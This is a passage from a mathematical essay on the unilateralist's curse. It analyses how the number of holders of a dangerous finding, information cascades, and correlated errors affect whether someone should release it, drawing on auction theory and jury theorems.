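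We can work this out with the yes-or-no tests from the last section, which are right 75% of the time. Each holder considers the finding in turn and knows that earlier holders considered it and stayed silent.

1. The first holder releases if her reading is favourable, so her silence means that it was unfavourable.
2. If the second holder's reading is favourable, the two readings cancel out. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, she then tosses a coin.
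3. If the second holder is silent too, the odds that release is good are about 0.24 to 1. A favourable reading multiplies them by three, to 0.71 to 1, which is still less than even. The third holder therefore stays silent whatever her test shows, and so does everyone after her.

The chance that release is good is 19% after two silences and still 19% after twenty, because the last eighteen holders would have stayed silent whatever their own tests showed. A holder who treated all twenty silences as independent judgments would be almost certain that release was harmful, even though a good finding has a 16% chance of ending up in such a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades break easily because they rest on so little information. Here, a later holder whose test is right 90% of the time should release on a favourable result, since release is then 68% likely to be good.

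Holders can avoid some of this confusion by telling one another when they decide against release. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, show that such announcements can matter a lot. In their model, firms compete to be first to invest in a project of unknown quality, and each may privately discover that it is bad. Suppose the project is equally likely to be good or bad and, if it is bad, each of two firms has a 50% chance of finding out by a certain date. A firm that has found nothing wrong by then should think the project 67% likely to be good. If both firms plan to invest on that date, with ties settled at random, their formula implies that the winner should lower this estimate to 57%, because its rival may have discovered that the project is bad and dropped out without saying so. But if firms always announce such discoveries, the winner should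 raise the estimate to 80%, because the rival's silence means that it has found nothing wrong either.

Bobtcheff and colleagues observe that drug companies often announce when they end a project, while scientists have little idea whether others are still working on something or have secretly abandoned it. Holders of a dangerous finding are usually in the scientists' position. If they know one another and report their decisions, each can respond to those decisions instead of guessing from silence.

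### Lone dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues raise a common objection to this caution, which is that history seems to favour people who went ahead alone. They accept that much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed, and that the caution they recommend might not have improved matters. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought a leak would do no good.

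A good overall record for unilateral action would be consistent with the model. With five naive holders and the usual prior, about 60% of the findings they release do good, and the average effect of release is positive, though the holders would do better with a higher threshold. But of the findings that only one of the five wants to release, just 11% do good. If lone dissenters have been right much more often than that, the other holders' silence probably did not come from independent, well-meant judgments about V.

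Bostrom and colleagues offer two main replies. First, the record may be misleading, because people remember the unilateral actions that turned out well, which may have been rarer but more dramatic than the failures. Second, past scholars may have been far too deferential to authority, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They suspect that this deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, and that honours for originality now encourage people to act alone.

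The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the second reply and argues that the pressures to conform are still strong. People who dissent risk punishment or lose funding and promotion, and most people are reluctant to go against their friends. In the model, this would mean that holders do not follow the naive rule. If social pressure has already raised their thresholds to about the right level, a further correction would make them withhold good findings, as the five holders who used 3.3 did.

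This is a reasonable objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for dangerous findings. The essay grants that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that the potential harms are widely understood in that case and that well-meaning people seldom act alone. The physicists of 1939 did not agree on the harms, and Joliot's team published in good faith. The essay's list of admirable unilateralists also includes Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who rescued people from others whose aims were very different from their own. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Ellsberg, whose colleagues were often involved in the conduct that the Pentagon Papers revealed.

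Ellsberg's case therefore counts against the assumption that the silent holders share the dissenter's aims. Bostrom and colleagues worry that an imagined vote among everyone able to leak the papers would have required him to keep quiet, and suggest that a wider electorate might have supported him. The corrected rule avoids the problem more directly. His colleagues stayed silent for reasons that had little to do with V, so their silence gave him little reason to raise his threshold.

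Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters much in most of life, because institutions already limit the harm one person's mistake can do. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even though she has many competitors, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. This challenges the premise that one person's action is enough and cannot be undone. Armstrong makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has no such safeguards.

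Dangerous findings are often among these exceptions. A journal that screens papers for possible misuse, as a group of journals agreed to do in the early 2000s, can serve the same purpose as the later drug trials. An author who submits a paper to it has not yet released anything, but she loses that protection if she describes the result at a conference or posts it online.

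## How the number of holders changes the outcome

Adding holders makes a naive group more dangerous, because each newcomer might also overestimate V. Careful holders raise their thresholds as the group grows, so adding holders can help or hurt. Their decisions improve with group size in the model with normal errors, but can get worse with yes-or-no evidence, where fifteen careful holders do worse than one holder deciding alone.

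### Normal errors

With the same prior and errors as before, the average value per finding for N holders who share a threshold T is

W(T) = E[V × (1 − Φ(T − V)^N)]

Naive holders use T = 0, and careful holders use the best shared threshold for N holders. The last column gives the value if the holders could pool their estimates and decide together, √(N/(N + 1)) × 0.40. Someone who knew V exactly would release every good finding and no bad ones, for an average of 0.40.

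| Number of holders | Naive rule | Best shared threshold | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

A second naive holder makes no difference on average. She changes the outcome only when her estimate is above zero and her colleague's is below it. The two estimates are equally reliable, so V averages zero in those cases. A third naive holder changes the outcome only when her estimate is above zero and both of her colleagues' estimates are below it, and then V is negative on average. The more colleagues a newcomer has, the more evidence there is against release when she changes the outcome. A very large naive group releases almost everything, which is worth nothing on average because the prior has a mean of zero.

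Careful holders do better in larger groups because the largest of many normal errors is easier to predict than a single error. As the group grows, the largest error increases on average but varies less, with a standard deviation of 1 for a lone holder, 0.59 for ten holders and 0.43 for a hundred. If V is exactly zero, the highest of ten estimates averages 1.54, and the best shared threshold for ten holders is 1.51. The average and the threshold are also within about 0.03 of each other for groups of two, four and five. A careful group therefore releases a finding roughly when its highest estimate is above what is usual for a finding of no value. Naive holders don't allow for the predictable part of the error, which grows with the group.

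Ten careful holders release 97% of findings with V = +1 and 6% of those with V = −1. A lone holder releases 84% and 16%, so the larger group does better on both counts. But results improve slowly as the number of holders grows, and a hundred careful holders still do worse than ten who can pool their estimates.

Bostrom and colleagues compare several arrangements for five agents and conclude that individual thresholds do nearly as well as methods that require communication. The averages support this, at 0.33 for the threshold and 0.36 for pooled estimates. The paper makes the same claim about the norm that only the tallest person decides, but the averages support it less well, since that norm is worth 0.28 regardless of the number of holders.

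### Yes-or-no evidence

Now suppose each holder has only the yes-or-no test from the earlier example, which is right 75% of the time, with even prior odds and equal stakes. Careful holders follow the randomised rule, releasing only some of the time after a favourable reading. The next table gives their calculated error rates. Its last column gives the average for naive holders, who release after every favourable reading.

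| Number of holders | Bad findings released | Good findings withheld | Average error, careful | Average error, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 44% | 11% | 27% | 30% |
| 15 | 43% | 18% | 30% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 42% | 19% | 31% | 50% |

The correction still helps. Fifteen naive holders release 98.7% of bad findings, and the randomised rule cuts this to 43% while withholding 18% of good ones. But fifteen careful holders make more mistakes than one holder would alone. A majority vote on their fifteen test results would be wrong only 1.7% of the time, so they waste most of the information they have.

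Beyond three holders, adding another barely changes the chance of a harmful release, but the group withholds good findings more often. Each newcomer makes the others withhold more, which slightly more than offsets her own releases. The group would do better if the newcomer always stayed silent, but holders can't arrange that without a way to assign roles.

### The limit for a very large group

The bottom row of the table is calculated as follows. Let p be the accuracy of the test and q the probability of benefit above which holders want release. If the harm of a bad release equals the benefit of a good one, q is 1/2, and if the harm is twice the benefit, q is 2/3. This calculation covers the case where p is greater than q, in which a lone holder would release after a favourable reading.

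As the group grows, each holder becomes less likely to release, but the expected number of holders who would release approaches a constant, which is m for a bad finding. A good finding produces favourable readings L = p/(1 − p) times as often, so its expected number is Lm. When many people each have a small, independent chance of acting, the probability that nobody acts is e raised to minus the expected number who act. The probability that nobody releases is therefore e^(−m) for a bad finding and e^(−Lm) for a good one.

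A holder with a favourable reading must be indifferent between release and silence. Her reading multiplies the odds that release is good by L, and the silence of the others multiplies them by e^(−Lm)/e^(−m). With even prior odds, the result must equal the odds she requires:

L × e^(−Lm)/e^(−m) = q/(1 − q)

We can rearrange this as

e^(−(L−1)m) = c, where c = q(1 − p)/((1 − q)p)

Since L − 1 = (2p − 1)/(1 − p), solving for e^(−m) and e^(−Lm) gives the two error rates:

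- P(release | bad) tends to 1 − c^((1−p)/(2p−1))
- P(silence | good) tends to c^(p/(2p−1))

For p = 0.75 and q = 1/2, c is 1/3. The two rates are then 1 − (1/3)^0.5, or 42%, and (1/3)^1.5, or 19%.

Holders who fear harm more can release fewer bad findings, but only by withholding more good ones. If q is 2/3, a very large group releases 18% of bad findings and withholds 54% of good ones. A lone holder makes each error 25% of the time, which is still better when a harmful release counts twice as much as a missed benefit. More accurate tests lower both error rates, but a very large group still does worse than a lone holder. With tests that are right 90% of the time, the group makes the wrong choice in 16% of cases and the lone holder in 10%.

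### How strong the evidence for release can be

The two models give opposite answers because of L, a *likelihood ratio* that measures how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if release is good than if it is bad. To avoid both kinds of error, a large group needs m to be close to zero and Lm to be large, which is possible only if L is large. With a test that is right 75% of the time, L is 3, and no holder can have stronger evidence for release than that. So whatever rule the holders share, a bad finding will produce, on average, at least a third as many would-be releasers as a good one.

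With normal errors, there is no such ceiling on the strength of one holder's evidence. An estimate of x is e^(2x) times as likely for a good finding (V = +1) as for a bad one (V = −1), which is about 7 times for an estimate of 1, 55 times for 2 and 400 times for 3. A large group can therefore set its threshold so high that almost no bad finding would reach it. Evidence that strong is rare, but a large enough group will contain somebody who has it.

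In a very large group, only the strongest possible evidence for release matters. With even odds and equal stakes, the calculation above gives an average error of just under 3% if the highest possible likelihood ratio is 100, and 0.4% if it is 1,000. The error falls to zero only if the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

Duggan and Martinelli (2001), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, prove a general version of this for juries. Their jurors can have impressions of any strength, whereas Feddersen and Pesendorfer's had only two possible impressions. As the jury grows, the probability of a wrong verdict goes to zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, less than all, to convict. If conviction must be unanimous, the probability goes to zero unless the likelihood ratio is bounded. In the abstract of a 1998 draft, they left out the condition that the ratio is bounded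 and wrote that unanimous juries keep making mistakes however large they are. They corrected this in June 1999 to say that without the condition the mistakes may disappear.

An example in the 1998 draft shows that the evidence has to be strong in a particular direction. Duggan and Martinelli let each juror's impression be a number from zero upwards, with high numbers pointing to guilt. The impressions follow exponential distributions, with rate λ if the defendant is innocent and a lower rate γ if he is guilty. Evidence of guilt can be arbitrarily strong, because very high numbers hardly ever occur for an innocent defendant. But the best possible evidence of innocence, an impression of zero, is only λ/γ times as likely if he is innocent. With even odds and equal costs, their formulas for a unanimous jury become

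- P(convict | innocent) = (γ/λ)^(λ/(λ−γ))
- P(acquit | guilty) = 1 − (γ/λ)^(γ/(λ−γ))

Neither formula depends on the number of jurors. If λ is three times γ, a jury of any size convicts 19% of the innocent and acquits 42% of the guilty. Holders with 75% accurate tests have the same limiting error rates, because one juror can acquit just as one holder can release, and the evidence for either step is never better than three to one. The jurors in this example never randomise, so randomising cannot cause the error.

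A large group can make the right decision about release only if a holder could get very strong evidence that release is good. Very strong evidence that release is bad does not help, because a holder who has it can only stay silent, and any other holder can still release the finding.

### When a very high estimate means little

The advantage of large careful groups in the first table therefore depends on the far end of the bell curve, where a modeller has least reason to trust it. To test how much this matters, we can replace the normal errors with errors from the Laplace distribution, which is also symmetric but makes large errors more common. Suppose V is equally likely to be +1 (a good finding) or −1 (a bad one), and the standard deviation of the errors is still 1. An estimate of 1 is then about 17 times as likely if the finding is good as if it is bad, and the same is true of an estimate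 of 5, since above 1 a higher estimate only shows that the holder has made a bigger error.

With the best shared threshold, a lone holder in this case is wrong 12% of the time, and groups of three or four are wrong about 8% of the time. Adding more holders then raises the error rate, which is about 10% with twenty holders and approaches 11% in very large groups.

There is probably also a limit to how strongly evidence can favour releasing a dangerous finding. A holder may have overlooked a way to misuse it, and a high estimate of its benefits doesn't make that less likely. If even the best case for release leaves a one-in-twenty chance of such an oversight, a very high estimate is no more reassuring than a moderately high one. The gains from having more holders in the normal model are better read as what careful holders could achieve under favourable conditions.

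### The same condition in auctions

Auction theorists had already found the condition while asking whether the price in a large auction reveals what the item is worth. Robert Wilson in 1977 and Paul Milgrom in 1979 proved that it can. *Revisiting the convergence theorem for competitive bidding in common value auctions* (Lee and Kim, 2022) reports that Wilson showed the winning bid converges to the true value almost surely, meaning with probability one, and that Milgrom showed it converges in probability, which is weaker. But Milgrom's paper, *A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information* (1979), also gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the bidders' information. Roughly, for each possible value, a bidder must be able to receive evidence that is arbitrarily more likely at that value than at any lower one, though no bidder has to know the value when she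 bids.

The oil companies in the earlier auction satisfy this condition. Their estimates are never more than 12 above the true value, so an estimate of 112 rules out any value below 100. Each company bids 12 less than its estimate, and with N companies the winning bid is on average 24/(N + 1) below the true value. The gap is 4.8 with four companies, 1.1 with twenty and 0.2 with a hundred. If the companies had only yes-or-no tests, many in a large auction would get favourable readings whether the tract was good or bad, so the winning bid would reveal little about the tract's quality.

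Martinelli (2002), in *Convergence results for unanimous voting*, shows that a unanimous vote can converge to the right decision as the number of voters grows only under a condition equivalent to Milgrom's. With some continuity assumptions, the condition also guarantees that a sequence of equilibria converging to the right decision exists, though the voters might still settle on a worse equilibrium.

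An auction with many winners doesn't need such strong evidence. Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin (2005), in *Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders*, describe an earlier result by Pesendorfer and Swinkels for auctions that sell many identical items at one price. If the number of bidders is known, the price converges to the true value as the numbers of winners and losers both grow without limit. The price then depends on a bidder ranked in the middle, whose estimate is similar to many others, much as a majority vote depends on the median voter. Holders lack this protection because a single extreme estimate decides release.

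### When nobody knows how many holders there are

So far, every holder has known N. Bostrom and colleagues note that judging release by the decisive case usually requires knowing or estimating the number of others, and a holder of a secret finding can often only guess. She can still make the correction by averaging over the possibilities. She should release if

Σ P(n) × P(others silent | x, n) × E(V | x, others silent, n) > 0

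where x is her estimate, P(n) is the probability she gives to there being n holders, and the sum runs over every possible n.

The middle factor reduces the weight of large groups. Her choice is certain to matter if she is alone, but with many colleagues it matters only if all of them stay silent, which is less likely. Being decisive is therefore evidence that there are few holders.

Suppose each holder of a finding thinks it equally likely that she is alone or one of five. The best threshold is 0 for a lone holder and 1.13 for five holders who share one. Solving the condition with normal errors gives a shared threshold of 0.23, well below the average of the two, 0.57. If a holder's estimate is 0.23 and she does have four colleagues, the chance that they all stay silent is 18%. Her decision changes the outcome only if any colleagues stay silent, and in that case she should be 85% sure that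 she is alone.

A holder's starting probabilities should also reflect the fact that a finding with five holders puts five people in her position. If half of all findings have one holder and half have five, she should start with a one-in-six chance that she is alone. In the decisive case this rises to 44%, and the best shared threshold is 0.72. A holder who makes only one of these two adjustments will be either too cautious or not cautious enough.

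Not knowing the number of holders lowers the average value per finding, even when holders allow for that uncertainty correctly. With the threshold of 0.72, the average is 0.28, compared with 0.31 if they always knew the number and 0.25 under the naive rule.

Harstad and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for auctions. If an equilibrium exists in which higher estimates lead to higher bids, each bidder bids a weighted average of the bids she would make if she knew the number of rivals. The weight on each possible number is its probability given that her bid is on the boundary between winning and losing. They also find that such an equilibrium may not exist when the number of bidders is too uncertain. In one example, the number of bidders is equally likely to be two or some larger number, and the equilibrium exists if the larger number is at most five but not if it is six or more.

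A win can mean different things at different bids. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, find a "winner's blessing" at low bids. A bidder who wins with a low bid has reason to think that she had few or no rivals, so she can infer less from her win about what other people's evidence showed. Similarly, a holder who may be alone can treat the silence of others as weaker evidence against release, since there may be no other holders.

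The number of holders may depend on V. *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2022) studies auctions in which the number of bidders depends on the item's true value and the bidders cannot observe that number. Even with many bidders, the winning bid can then, with high probability, be the same whether the item is worth a lot or a little. For release, the direction of the effect depends on why some findings have more holders. If promising research attracts more laboratories, good findings will tend to have more holders than bad ones. A holder who supposes that nobody else would release the finding should then consider that there may be few other holders because the finding is bad, and raise her threshold further. If instead harmful findings are the ones that many laboratories can easily make, a small number of holders is mildly good news, and she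 should raise her threshold less.

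## How correlated errors change the outcome

The results so far assume that holders' errors are independent, but people who work on the same problem often make the same mistakes. If an official threat assessment is wrong, every laboratory that relies on it misjudges V in the same direction.

### Where shared errors come from

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reviews research on groups whose members' opinions are correlated. Two of the causes he describes apply directly to holders. They may use the same sources, like a committee of engineers who all read the same technical reports, and they may influence one another through discussion. Training has a similar effect. If students in a field learn that openness is nearly always beneficial, they will all tend to overestimate the benefits of release.

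A simple model splits each holder's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of her own:

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

All the parts are independent and standard normal, so each holder's error still has a standard deviation of 1, and any two holders' errors have correlation ρ. The errors are independent at ρ = 0 and identical at ρ = 1.

We can think of ρ as the share of evidence that holders have in common. Suppose each holder averages the results of ten equally reliable studies, and four of the ten are the same for everyone. The correlation between any two holders' errors is then 0.4.

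Cooke (2025) measured this kind of correlation in *Wisdom or Madness*, using data from panels of specialists who had estimated quantities in their own fields whose true values were known or became known later. He selected 40 panels that each had at least ten experts and ten such quantities, with 698 experts and 586 quantities in total. For each quantity, the experts had stated a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cooke worked out where the true value fell within each expert's stated distribution, then correlated these positions between experts on the same panel. The average correlation was 0.39. He notes that scientists on a panel "have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other."

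The figure is only a rough guide to ρ. It measures the correlation between percentiles, not between errors in the original units, and it comes from questions with checkable answers. Holders judging the value of release may share more of their error than the figure suggests, because their answers depend on common assumptions about how people will use a finding. They may also share less, because they weigh benefits and harms differently. But a ρ near zero would be surprising.

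### Fewer harmful releases by naive holders

The shared part raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which holder is most optimistic. It averages zero over many findings, so on average only the holders' own parts push the highest estimate above V. The expected largest error is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. For five holders, it falls from 1.16 to 0.82 at ρ = 0.5 and to 0.37 at ρ = 0.9.

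To find the chance of a release, we first fix the shared part at some value s. The holders' remaining errors are then independent, and all N naive holders stay silent with probability

Φ((−V − √ρ × s)/√(1 − ρ))^N

Averaging this over the possible values of s gives the probability of silence. The table shows the chance that at least one naive holder releases a finding with V = −1.

| Number of holders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
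|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 34% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 41% | 16% |

If all holders make identical errors, they all make the same decision, so a hundred are no more likely to release the finding than one. If the errors are only partly correlated, the risk still rises towards certainty as the group grows, but more slowly than if they were independent. When ρ is 0.4, close to Cooke's figure, a group of five naive holders releases the finding 45% of the time and a group of twenty 72%.

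The risk falls from left to right in every row with more than one holder. This pattern follows from *Slepian's inequality*, which David Slepian published in 1962. It compares two groups of jointly normal variables that have the same means and variances, where every pair in the first group has at least as high a correlation as the matching pair in the second. The variables in the first group are then at least as likely to all stay below any given threshold. Positive correlation between normal estimates therefore makes it less likely that at least one passes the threshold for release. The pairs need not all have the same correlation, so the result also covers a field in which some laboratories share a supervisor and others have had no contact.

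Correlation gives less protection against very harmful findings. At ρ = 0.5, twenty naive holders release a finding with V = −1 about as often as six independent holders would. If V is −2, they release it 20% of the time, as often as nine or ten independent holders would. For such a finding to look good, a holder's error usually needs an unusually large individual part as well as an unfavourable shared part, and each additional holder adds another chance of a large individual part.

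Correlation also makes holders more likely to withhold good findings. Five naive holders with independent errors almost never withhold a finding with V = +1, but they withhold 1.5% of these findings at ρ = 0.5 and 16% at ρ = 1, the same rate as a single holder.

### Why the usual effective number is too low

A common way to allow for correlation is to ask how many independent estimates would be as informative as the correlated ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) show that, when errors are jointly normal, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number are "remarkably low."

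For equally accurate estimates that all have the same correlation, the number is easy to derive. The variance of the average of N independent errors is 1/N. With correlation ρ it is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, so the average is as accurate as that of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, no number of holders can together provide more information than two independent ones.

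The effective number describes the average of the estimates, so it doesn't fit the formula for unilateral release, where the highest estimate determines whether naive holders release. The next table compares the effective number with the number of independent holders who would pose the same risk, for ρ = 0.5 and V = −1.

| Actual number of holders | Effective number for the average | Independent holders with the same risk of release |
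|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.7 |

As errors become more correlated, extra holders stop adding much information long before they stop adding risk. Someone who counted twenty holders as 1.9 independent ones would put the risk of a harmful release at 28%, when it is 65%.

### Affiliation, a stronger kind of dependence

Slepian's inequality holds for normal errors but not for every kind. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, points out that the accuracy of individual votes and the correlation between each pair do not determine how a whole group behaves. In one contrived example, positive correlation makes release more likely. Three holders each have a 50% chance of wanting to release a harmful finding. For 80% of findings, either exactly one of them or all three want to release it, with the four possible patterns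 equally likely. For the other 20%, all three favour release or all three favour silence, with equal probability. The correlation between any two holders is 0.2. All three stay silent only 10% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they were independent.

Auction theory uses a condition that rules out such cases. Milgrom and Weber, whose second-price bidding rule appeared earlier, assume that bidders' estimates are *affiliated*. Roughly, in Milgrom and Weber's explanation, a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. The exact condition compares any two lists of values, z and z′. Let z ∨ z′ be the list that takes the larger value in each position and z ∧ z′ the list that takes the smaller one. If f is the joint probability density, then affiliation requires

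f(z ∨ z′) × f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z) × f(z′)

With two bidders, the condition is that the probability of both estimates being high times the probability of both being low is at least the product of the probabilities of the two mixed cases. The three holders' case fails this condition. If z is the pattern in which only the first holder wants to release and z′ is the pattern in which only the second does, then z ∨ z′ is the pattern in which exactly those two do, which never occurs.

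If holders' errors are affiliated, correlation cannot raise the risk of release, even if the errors are not normally distributed. Learning that one error is low never makes it less likely that the next one is low, so the chance that all of them are low is at least as great as if the errors were independent, as long as each holder's individual chance of error stays the same.

Independent variables satisfy the affiliation condition as an equality, so *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models* calls affiliation a generalization of independence. The paper lists media, education and culture among the many reasons real people's information is unlikely to be independent.

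Estimates can be affiliated even when their errors are independent, as in Milgrom and Weber's model of mineral rights, where the companies' estimates all depend on the value of the same tract. Holders' estimates of V are related in the same way. With the usual prior, two holders' estimates have a correlation of 0.5 when their errors are independent, and 0.75 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. So if laboratories tend to agree, we cannot tell from this alone whether they share a mistake or have all found the truth.

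Dependence between bidders can also affect bids for a reason unrelated to the winner's curse. *The Affiliation Effect in First-Price Auctions* (Pinkse and Tan, 2005) studies bidders who each know what the item is worth to them, but whose valuations are affiliated. A bidder who wins learns that the competition was weaker than she had thought, so it can make sense to bid less as the number of bidders grows. Bids that fall when there are more bidders therefore don't prove that bidders are allowing for the winner's curse. This effect has no counterpart in release, because a holder gains nothing from beating weak competition.

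### A smaller correction for careful holders

A careful holder learns less from the others' silence if their errors are correlated with hers. A colleague who relied on the same studies would probably have reached a similar estimate, so that colleague's silence adds little to the evidence the holder already has.

The two-holder threshold can be solved as before. Suppose the first holder's estimate is T. Her colleague's estimate then has a mean of (1 + ρ)T/2 and a variance of (1 − ρ)(3 + ρ)/2. If the first holder knew both estimates, she would expect V to be their sum divided by 3 + ρ, so she is indifferent when her own estimate and the average estimate of a silent colleague add up to zero:

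T + (1 + ρ)T/2 − √((1 − ρ)(3 + ρ)/2) × φ(b)/Φ(b) = 0

Here b is the distance from the mean of the colleague's estimate to the threshold, in standard deviations. Rearranging gives

T = √(2(1 − ρ)/(3 + ρ)) × φ(b)/Φ(b), with b = T√((1 − ρ)/(2(3 + ρ)))

At ρ = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition, which has a threshold of 0.54. The next table adds the thresholds for higher correlations, the corresponding thresholds for five holders, and the average value per finding that five holders achieve. The figures for five holders come from a numerical calculation.

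| Correlation (ρ) | Best threshold, two holders | Best threshold, five holders | Average value, five naive holders | Average value, five careful holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The smaller correction can change a decision. In the earlier example, a holder with an estimate of 0.70 and one naive colleague had to stay silent, because the expected value of V in the decisive case was −0.05. At ρ = 0.5 that value is 0.03, so she should release.

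Correlated errors help naive holders on average, because there are fewer separate errors for the most optimistic of them to act on. Careful holders already allow for those errors, so correlation hurts them, mainly by leaving them with less information. At ρ = 0.5, even with the best threshold, five careful holders release about 12% of findings with V = −1 and withhold about 12% of those with V = +1, up from 8% and 5% with independent errors.

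A holder will rarely know ρ, but she doesn't need a precise value. If five holders use the threshold for independent errors when ρ is really 0.5, they lose about 0.01 per finding, and they lose about as much if they make the opposite mistake. Treating five copies of one opinion as five separate opinions is a more serious mistake. If the errors are identical and all five holders use a threshold of 1.13, the average value drops from 0.28 to about 0.2, roughly what naive holders with independent errors would achieve.

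### What agreement is worth

When holders' errors are correlated, each holder needs less correction, but agreement among them is also weaker evidence that release is good. Suppose five holders compare their estimates of V and the average is 1. Release is 98% likely to be good if their errors are independent, but 85% likely if ρ = 0.5. With twenty holders and the same average and correlation, the probability rises only to 87%. For a single holder with an estimate of 1, it is 76%.

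Comparing estimates cannot remove the shared error. As more holders take part, the average estimate approaches V plus √ρ times the shared part, and the holders cannot tell from their estimates how much of that sum is V. At ρ = 0.5, an unlimited number of holders who pooled their estimates would still release about 8% of findings with V = −1, whereas they would release none if their errors were independent.

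Research on Condorcet's jury theorem found a similar limit for majority votes. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the theorem can still hold when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is low enough, and that the limit is lower for larger juries. By Kaniovski's account, Ladha found that positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy, but that a majority still does better than a single juror if the correlation is below the limit. Bostrom and colleagues overstate this result in a note to their 2013 version, where they cite Ladha's work for the claim that some correlation "does not reduce majority voting performance".

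Kaniovski's first theorem also shows that positive correlation makes a competent jury less accurate, and that enlarging a correlated jury can lower its accuracy until it reaches a certain size. His second theorem describes a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect, so the size of the loss depends on the form of the correlation as well as its strength.

In the shared-error model, a majority vote gets worse as ρ rises. If five naive holders voted on a finding with V = −1, the majority would wrongly favour release 3% of the time at ρ = 0, 11% at ρ = 0.5 and 16% at ρ = 1. If any one of them could release it alone, the chance of release would be 58%, 41% and 16% respectively. Voting therefore prevents many harmful releases when the errors are mostly separate, and none when they are identical. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar reservation in recommending a majority vote,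 which they expect to reduce systematic bias if individual biases are at least partly independent.

Pivato later proved that a large group can escape this limit if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Under that condition, a broad class of voting rules, including majority rule, gives the right answer in a large enough population. He shows that the condition can hold in a social network that is not too densely connected, and that it can still hold after deliberation in which nobody is too influential. The shared-error model does not meet this condition, because ρ stays the same however many holders there are. It is closer to a case that Franz Dietrich and Christian List described in 2004, in which all voters depend on a small set of unreliable sources. In Pivato's summary, even a very large population is then no more reliable than those sources.

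Experts may therefore agree unanimously only because they share the same error. In Cooke's panels, agreement by itself did not predict how well a panel performed. Cooke checked whether experts' 90% ranges contained the true values, and found that experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be more accurate on panels that were accurate overall and less accurate on panels that were not.

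Correlation also makes it harder to learn from history. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues say that even a long record of successful unilateral action could be luck if the outcomes were correlated. Many separate decisions to publish or invent could in effect have been a single bet on the benefits of science, and one successful bet is weak evidence that the policy behind it was wise.

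### Getting evidence that others do not share

Holders can sometimes do better by comparing reasons instead of conclusions. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studies a decision maker who consults experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. A decision maker who knows which evidence the experts share can count it only once.

The example of the ten studies shows how much accuracy this could add. Suppose twenty holders each rely on ten studies, five of which they all share, so that ρ is 0.5. If they average their estimates, the result is as accurate as 1.9 independent estimates. But they have 105 different studies between them (the five shared ones and five more for each holder), and averaging those directly is as accurate as 10.5 independent estimates. Averaging the estimates gives the five shared studies half of the weight, while averaging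 the studies gives them less than 5%.

This works only if the common error comes from the shared studies. If all 105 studies rest on the same false assumption about who would misuse the finding, counting them correctly does not help. The holders may also be unable to exchange their evidence safely, for the same reasons that release is risky.

It can therefore be better to consult someone with a different background than another expert in the same field. Adding a second estimate that is as accurate as the first, but whose error has a correlation of 0.9 with the first's, increases precision (the inverse of error variance) by only 5%. Adding an independent estimate with three times the error variance increases it by 33%, if the holder weights the two correctly. Milgrom and Weber describe a similar effect in auctions, where a bidder's expected profit seems to depend more on the privacy of her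 information than on its accuracy. Even a poorly informed bidder may make money if nobody else has her information, whereas a group of holders benefits from an independent estimate because it adds information the others lack.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a paper in *Psychometrika*, notes that researchers had no overall model of the sources of dependence between judges, and tries to build one from basic features of the situation in which judges make their estimates. Such a model could help a holder tell which colleagues would give her an independent second opinion.

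### Correlated rules

Holders who follow the same rule can also make correlated decisions when their errors are uncorrelated. Bostrom and colleagues note that agents who know they are identical and cannot communicate will use the same strategy. If five such holders all use a threshold of 1.13, they will respond to a given estimate of V in the same way, but each holder's estimate will still have its own error.

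Pivato similarly counts strategic voting as a source of correlation, because voters who all assume their own vote will decide the outcome may vote against their private evidence at the same time, even if they have nothing else in common.

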